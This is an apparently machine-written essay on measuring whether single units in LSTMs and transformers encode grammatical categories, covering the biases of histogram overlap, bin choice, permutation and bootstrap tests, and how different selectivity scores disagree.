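Verb phrases need another version of this test, because whether a word is inside one doesn't depend on the word alone. One could pick two random words, one to open a phrase and one to close it, and label everything between them as inside. With "of" and "said", for example, each "of" would start a phrase that lasted until the next "said". A unit that separated inside from outside equally well for these phrases and for real verb phrases would be a general-purpose memory for recent events.

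Of two criticisms of control tasks for probes, only the second is also a problem for single units. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probe was applied to an untrained model, so the random task measures the model's activations as well as the probe. This flaw becomes an advantage when testing units, because a histogram of one unit has almost no capacity to memorise words and any success must come from the unit. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed label removes all ambiguity, so a simple look-up table can solve the task. This limits the control for units too, since passing it would show that a unit groups nouns better than arbitrary lists of words, but not that it can distinguish the noun "plan" from the verb.

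### An experiment that would decide the question

To decide between these explanations, researchers would train several LSTMs on plain text and use a treebank only for the labels. For each category, they would choose the unit with the lowest overlap on one part of the corpus, then measure that unit on new sentences in which the category and the features that usually accompany it occur separately.

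For nouns, one pair could be "It went according to plan" and "They were hoping to plan". The final word, its position and the word before it are the same, but "plan" is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. A unit that separates many such pairs can't be relying on the word, its position or the word before it.

For verb phrases, the researchers would record the unit at the word "house" in four unfinished sentences. Each has ten tokens, including any comma.

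| | Text so far | Inside a VP? | Verb already read? | Main or embedded verb still to come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late on Monday, the painter near the old house | no | no | yes |
| 2 | Late on Monday, they painted near the old house | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | On Monday they said the painter near the old house | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | When they left, the painter near the old house | no | yes | yes |

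Sentences 3 and 4 are the critical pair because they end with the same six words, and each contains a verb and needs another. In sentence 3, the verb phrase that began at "said" is still open, while in sentence 4 the verb phrase "left" has closed. The comma in sentence 4 could also distinguish the two, so the full set of sentences would need commas in both conditions, along with many different words and structures.

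A real verb-phrase unit would have one value in sentences 2 and 3 and another in 1 and 4. If the unit's value set sentence 1 apart from the other three, it would probably be recording that a verb had occurred. If its value set sentence 2 apart, the unit would be tracking the need for a verb or responding only to the last few words. If no single unit separated sentences 3 and 4 but a weighted sum of several units did, the network would represent the category across those units rather than in one.

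## Whether the verdict depends on the choice of score and the size of the sample

Comparing the noun "plan" with the verb "plan" rules out several rival explanations but leaves few words to compare. The measured overlap of two small samples is usually too low, because two random samples from the same text hardly ever have identical histograms, and the score treats every chance difference between them as separation. A unit unrelated to a category will therefore seem to separate it slightly, and more so if the category is rare.

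### Two samples from the same distribution

Suppose a unit's values have the same distribution inside and outside a category, so the true overlap is 1. A researcher records $n$ values from each class and sorts them into $K$ bins that each cover an equal share of the distribution.

1. The number of inside words in a bin averages $n/K$, and with many bins its variance is also about $n/K$. Dividing the count by $n$ gives the share $p_k$, with a variance of about $1/(Kn)$.
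2. The outside share $q_k$ has the same variance. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference $p_k - q_k$ has an average of 0 and a variance of $2/(Kn)$.
3. For a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The average of $|p_k - q_k|$ is therefore $2/\sqrt{\pi K n}$.
4. The overlap is 1 minus half the sum of these differences over $K$ bins:

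$$E[O] \approx 1 - \frac{K}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi K n}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{K}{\pi n}}$$

With 50 bins and 200 words per class, the expected overlap is 0.72, although the unit carries no information at all.

| Words per class | 20 bins | 50 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A sample of 200 is realistic. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, accepted any grammatical category with at least 200 examples and matched those examples with an equal number of other words.

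If the classes have different sizes, $n_1$ and $n_2$, the shortfall becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{2\pi}\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

The value of this expression depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 50 bins and a very large number of words outside the category, the expected overlap is 0.80 for a category of 200 words and 0.98 for one of 20,000. Ranking categories by overlap would therefore make rare categories look more selective even if the unit's activation were unrelated to all of them.

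The bias is much smaller for units that do separate a category. It comes from bins where the two bars are nearly equal, because the smaller bar there is whichever one fell short by chance. If one bar is clearly taller, the same class has the smaller bar in almost every sample, and its errors average out.

This problem does not affect the published noun scores, which are between 0.03 and 0.07. Okamoto and colleagues held out about 4,860 sentences for testing, or close to 100,000 words if the sentences averaged 20 words each. If a tenth of those words were nouns, a unit unrelated to nouns would have an expected overlap of 0.96, even with 100 bins.

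### Bins and whole-number peaks

Merging two bins can raise the overlap but never lower it, because the smaller of two sums is at least as large as the sum of the two smaller parts:

$$\min(a+b,\ c+d) \ \ge\ \min(a,c) + \min(b,d)$$

The overlap score understates the separation between categories when the bins are too wide and overstates it when they are too narrow. In an LSTM, the score also depends on where the bin edges fall, because cell-state values cluster around whole numbers.

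A unit might be close to −1 on every noun and on 6 per cent of other words, and close to 0 on the rest, half of them slightly below 0 and half slightly above. Its value normally stays between −2 and 2, but reaches 98 in one long sentence. Fifty equal bins between the minimum and the maximum are then each 2 wide, with edges at −2, 0, 2 and so on. The first bin holds all the nouns and 53 per cent of the other words, so the overlap is 0.53. Moving the edges down by 0.5, to −2.5, −0.5, 1.5 and so on, puts the peaks at −1 and 0 into different bins and reduces the overlap to 0.06.

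Narrow bins can also separate values whose difference probably doesn't matter to the network, such as nouns that gather at −1.00 and other words at −0.98. For these units, one bin per whole number is a sensible choice, with edges at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and so on. This also keeps the number of bins low. With 200 words per class, an unselective unit has an expected overlap of 0.89 with seven bins, compared with 0.72 with fifty bins.

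Varying the bins with the sample size, as Park's R function does, helps with noise but wouldn't necessarily put the edges between the peaks.

### Choosing the lowest of 1,000 units

Reporting only the best unit lowers the reported overlap further. In the example with 50 bins and 200 words per class, the estimated overlap of an unselective unit has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the units varied independently, the lowest overlap among 200 such units would average about 0.64, and the lowest among 1,000 about 0.62. Real units are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

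Choosing the unit with the lowest estimated overlap also makes good units look better than they are. Suppose ten units all have a true overlap of 0.30, made up of 15 per cent misses and 15 per cent false alarms. With 200 words per class, the lowest of the ten estimates would average about 0.25. In general, the chosen unit has the lowest estimate partly because it separates the classes well and partly because of sampling luck, which won't carry over to new text.

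Choosing the unit on one half of the corpus and scoring it on the other removes the advantage from selection. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, likewise recommend testing an explanation of a neuron on data that was not used to produce it. However, a new histogram on the second half still has the small-sample bias.

To remove that too, one can fix the whole guessing rule in advance:

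1. On the first half, choose the unit and record which bins have the taller bar for "inside".
2. On the second half, guess "inside" for every word in those bins.
3. Add the share of inside words that the rule misses to the share of outside words that it wrongly accepts.

For an unselective unit, this sum averages exactly 1, because any rule accepts the same share of both classes. For a selective unit, it averages slightly more than the true overlap for those bins, because the rule comes from a sample and can't be better than the ideal rule. The overlap from a histogram on the second half averages less than the true overlap, so reporting both gives a useful range.

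### Shuffled labels and resampled sentences

A permutation test measures how low the overlap could fall by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels perhaps 1,000 times and, as with the random categories, has to search all the units for the lowest overlap after each shuffle. If only 3 of the 1,000 shuffles give an overlap as low as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it.

Pastore's software includes a permutation test of whether the true overlap is 1, with an option for paired data that exchanges values only within each pair. That option would suit the paired sentences ending in "plan".

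The bootstrap instead estimates uncertainty. It draws new samples from the recorded words, with replacement, and recalculates the overlap each time. Pastore's function reports the spread of these results and estimates the bias as their average difference from the original estimate. For histograms, subtracting this difference removes only part of the bias. In the example with an expected overlap of 0.72, the resamples would average about 0.60, because resampling adds more noise. The correction of 0.12 then raises the estimate to 0.84, still below the true overlap of 1.

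In running text, neighbouring words have related cell states and often the same phrase label, so a thousand words from fifty sentences contain much less independent evidence than a thousand words from a thousand sentences. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole sentences, not individual words. A permutation test for phrases can give each sentence the label sequence of another sentence of the same length, which preserves realistic runs of the same label.

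### Estimating overlap without bins

Kernel density estimation replaces each recorded value with a small bell curve and averages these into one smooth curve. Pastore's function then compares the smooth curves at 1,024 equally spaced points by default. This method has no bin edges, but the width of the bell curves has much the same effect as bin width. With a width of 0.4, a spike at 0 and a spike at 1 become curves that overlap by 0.21, although the original values never coincide. For a unit with sharp peaks, the smoothing has to be much narrower than the gap between whole numbers.

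Johno and Nakamoto avoid both choices by using a decision tree. Their method considers cut-offs halfway between neighbouring recorded values and looks for the set that best separates the two classes. It then counts the members of the smaller class in each resulting interval as errors. In one simulation with 10,000 values, the method placed the cut-off at 0.355, when the true cut-off was 0.347, and estimated the minimum error as 0.140, when the true minimum was 0.145. Johno and Nakamoto also prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows.

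However, the user has to know how many times the two curves cross. The method misses real separation with too few cut-offs and starts to fit noise with too many. For two samples of 200 from the same distribution, the expected overlap is about 0.91 with one cut-off and 0.87 with two, both much closer to the true value of 1 than 0.72 is.

Komaba, Johno and Nakamoto, in *A novel statistical approach for two-sample testing based on the overlap coefficient*, turned this estimator into a test of whether two samples differ. They proved that the version with one cut-off is equivalent to the older Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In simulations of 20,000 trials per sample size, the version with two cut-offs detected differences in shape better than the other tests they tried when the averages and variances were equal. Because it allows for more complicated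 patterns, it loses some power to detect simple ones. When only the averages differed, it did worse than the version with one cut-off, and Welch's t-test, which compares averages directly, did best.

### Other selectivity scores

The overlap is one of several ways to compare two sets of activations. In the table, $a$ is a unit's activation and $\mu$ its average within a class. At the $i$-th cut-off from the top, $P_i$ is precision (the share of accepted words that belong to the category) and $R_i$ is recall (the share of the category's words that are accepted).

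| Score | Formula | Depends on the order of the values? | Depends on how common the category is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | $\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$ | no | no |
| AUC | $P(a_{in} > a_{out}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_{in} = a_{out})$ | yes | no |
| Difference of means | $\mu_{in} - \mu_{out}$ | yes | no |
| Class selectivity index | $(\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max})/(\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max})$ | yes | no |
| Average precision | $\sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})P_i$ | yes | yes |
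| Mutual information | $\sum_{k,y} P(k,y)\log_2 \frac{P(k,y)}{P(k)P(y)}$ | no | yes |

(In the last row, $k$ is the bin and $y$ the label.)

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, several of these scores can be converted into one another. If the means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. The overlap of 0.28 for verb phrases corresponds to $d = 2.16$ and an AUC of 0.94. The same unit can therefore seem mediocre or excellent depending on which score appears in the paper.

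With other shapes, the scores can contradict each other. The next table compares that pair of bell curves with two invented units. The two-peaked unit has the value −1 on half of the inside words, 1 on the other half, and 0 on every outside word. The noun unit is the earlier example that always resets to −1 on nouns. For simplicity, both classes are equally common, and each score uses whichever direction, high or low, works better.

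| Unit | Overlap | Mutual information, bits | AUC | Difference of means | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked unit | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Noun unit | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| Bell curves, standard deviation 1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 2.16 | 0.94 |

The two-peaked unit gets a perfect score on overlap and mutual information, and the bell curves do worst of the three. The other scores reverse this order. The two-peaked unit's AUC is no better than chance, because its activations for half of the inside words are higher than for every outside word, and its activations for the other half are lower.

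Two units with the same overlap can also differ in mutual information. Suppose both have an overlap of 0.30, again with equally common classes. The first unit has a value found only in the correct class for 70 per cent of the words in each class, and a value shared by both classes for the remaining 30 per cent. The second has only two values, and for 15 per cent of the words in each class it takes the value that usually indicates the other class. Both have an error rate of 15 per cent, but the first carries 0.70 bits and the second only 0.39, because the first unit's errors all occur at the shared value and its other values identify the class with certainty.

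Mutual information is also biased in small samples, but upwards. With 50 bins and 200 words per class, an unselective unit would appear to carry about 0.09 bits.

The class selectivity index is unsuitable for cell states because cell states can be negative. The noun unit averages −1 on nouns and 0.25 on other words, which gives an index of −1.67 on a scale that should run from 0 to 1. *Selectivity considered harmful* adds a tiny constant to the denominator to handle units that never respond, but that doesn't help with negative averages.

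### A butterfly detector that mostly finds other things

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several scores to the same units of AlexNet, an image classifier. They analysed 5,210 units in three layers, using the units' activations for 721,536 images that the network classified correctly.

In one layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, where precision was the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belonged to one class. The strictest score was the share of a class's images that activated a unit more than any image from another class did, and the best unit in the network reached 8 per cent.

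One unit in another layer shows how this can happen. Of its 60 most activating images, 59 were Monarch butterflies, and its selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 of the others didn't activate the unit at all. An index of 0.92 means that the average activation was 24 times as high for Monarchs as for other images. The average for other images was low because most of them didn't activate the unit, though tens of thousands did.

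The overlap score would also have made this unit look more selective than it was. Gale and colleagues found that the best single cut-off gave a hit rate 0.82 higher than its false-alarm rate, which implies an overlap of at most 0.18. That is lower, and so better, than the 0.28 for verb phrases. Yet they report that over 99 per cent of the images above the cut-off were not Monarchs, though their other figures imply slightly under 99 per cent. Only about one image in 580 was a Monarch, so even a low false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than hits.

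Gale and colleagues concluded that such units are not object detectors, though they accepted that the required standard is partly a matter of terminology. Their argument is weaker for grammar, where the categories are much more common, but it still applies. If nouns make up 10 per cent of the words, 35 per cent of the words on which the invented noun unit is at −1 are not nouns, even though the overlap is 0.06.

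### Does the score notice when the label is wrong?

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by introducing errors into the labels. In the missing-labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the examples that had it. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to randomly chosen examples that lacked it, until it was twice as common. A reliable score should get worse in both tests. They ran the tests on real units in vision and language models and on ideal units that matched a concept perfectly.

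The table gives the percentage of real units for which each score got noticeably worse.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Average precision | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| AUC | 52.8 | 99.99 |
| Difference of means | 59.8 | 99.3 |

(Intersection over union counts the examples with both a high activation and the label, then divides by those with at least one of the two. The AUC and average precision here use the unit to predict the label, as in the rest of this discussion. Oikarinen and colleagues call these the inverse versions. They class inverse average precision as borderline, because it narrowly failed for ideal units.)

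The failures come mainly from rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't include the histogram overlap, but its result for an ideal unit is easy to work out. Suppose a unit is on for 10 per cent of words and the label covers a random half of those. The unit is on for every labelled word and for 5 of every 95 unlabelled words, so the overlap is 0.05. That looks excellent, even though half of the words that turn the unit on lack the label. Removing the label from that half lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.69 and the intersection over union from 1 to 0.5.

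So a low overlap for a rare category doesn't show that the unit matches that category rather than one twice as large. A unit with a low overlap for common nouns might respond to a wider group of words that includes them. For verb phrases, which cover 70 per cent of words, the same mismatch would raise the overlap from 0 to 0.54, which would be easy to notice.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose role was already known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and checked which score rated the correct explanation highest. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 on a scale where random guessing gives about 0. Sampling mattered as much as the formula. When they calculated correlation from 25 highly activating inputs and 25 random ones, a common way to save labour, its result dropped to 0.66.

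Which score is better depends on the purpose. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to know whether a description accounts for everything a unit does, and the noun unit's correlation of −0.30 is a fair verdict by that standard. The overlap is the score to use for finding out whether a noun can be identified from the unit's value.

### Different methods choose different neurons

Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons by their relevance to a part of speech, in three transformers with 768 neurons per layer. One method used the difference of means, one used intersection over union, three used the weights of regularized linear classifiers, and one was the bell-curve probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. Because nobody knows the correct ranking, Fan and colleagues measured how well each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons agreed with a consensus of the methods.

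In BERT, the difference of means had the highest agreement, 0.53, and the bell-curve probe had the lowest, 0.17, compared with 0.02 for random neurons. The top neurons chosen by difference of means overlapped by up to 66 per cent with those chosen by one linear classifier, but by at most 30 per cent with those chosen by intersection over union.

However, methods can agree without being accurate. Neither the difference of means nor the linear classifiers can detect a two-peaked unit considered on its own, so they would agree in leaving it out. The bell-curve probe can find such a unit, but doing so would lower its agreement score. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a method that found an entirely different set of neurons would score poorly. They also suspect, from earlier work, that the bell-curve probe memorises its task, so its low agreement may instead reflect a weakness in the probe.

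Ablation gives a more direct comparison. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons for each of several emotions in a text, set the top 30 per cent to zero and measured the change in accuracy.

| Ranking | GPT-2: target emotion | GPT-2: other emotions | Llama: target emotion | Llama: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | −0.52 | −0.09 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
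| Classifier weights | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Average absolute activation | −0.74 | −0.10 | −0.81 | −0.51 |

The difference of means, which had the highest agreement in the other study, chose neurons in Llama that mattered just as much for the other emotions as for the target. Choosing neurons by average absolute activation did the most damage to the target emotion, but this isn't really a selectivity score, because a neuron can be highly active for everything. On a set of film reviews, the top neurons for positive and negative reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent.

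### Reading a neuron by ranges

Haider and colleagues proposed assigning a category to a range of a neuron's values instead of to the whole neuron. The range is the neuron's average activation for that category, plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. They tested this by setting a neuron to zero only when its value fell within the range.

For topics of encyclopedia articles in GPT-2, this lowered accuracy on the target topic by 0.78, nearly as much as the 0.81 from removing the neurons completely. Accuracy on the other topics fell by only 0.015, compared with 0.154 under complete removal. In Llama the side effects remained large. For news topics, accuracy on the other topics fell by 0.48, compared with 0.66. Some of the benefit may come from changing fewer values.

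The method depends on the ranges being different, and often they aren't. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between categories as limited, but their own figures vary widely. In BERT, 86 per cent of the comparisons between encyclopedia topics had an overlap below 25 per cent. In Llama, only 4 per cent of those between emotions did, and 42 per cent had an overlap above 75 per cent. (They calculated these figures using AUC, so they may differ from the common area.)

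An LSTM's noun unit is a natural candidate for this approach, since only its values near −1 are related to nouns. But the range formula assumes a single bell-shaped peak. For the two-peaked unit, the category's values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the range runs from −2.5 to 2.5 and includes every word outside the category. Using the bins where the bar for words in the category is taller than the bar for other words would describe both units correctly.

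### Which score suits which question

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Does the unit's value contain information about the category, in any form? | Overlap, or mutual information if it matters how certain each value is |
| Can a single cut-off, or a single gate, read the category from the unit? | AUC, or the version of overlap with one cut-off |
| If the unit marks a word in running text, is the word likely to be in the category? | Precision at a stated cut-off, or average precision |
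| Does the category account for most of what the unit does? | Correlation |
| Does the unit follow this category or a broader one? | Intersection over union, on text with the natural class frequencies |

The difference of means is quick to calculate and useful for a first search, but it favours units with a large range unless one divides it by the spread. There is no good reason to use the class selectivity index for cell states.

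The histograms are still needed, whichever of these scores is used. Two histograms with stated bins, word counts and class frequencies would let a reader calculate the overlap, estimate all the other scores in the table, and see whether the unit's activations have one peak or several.
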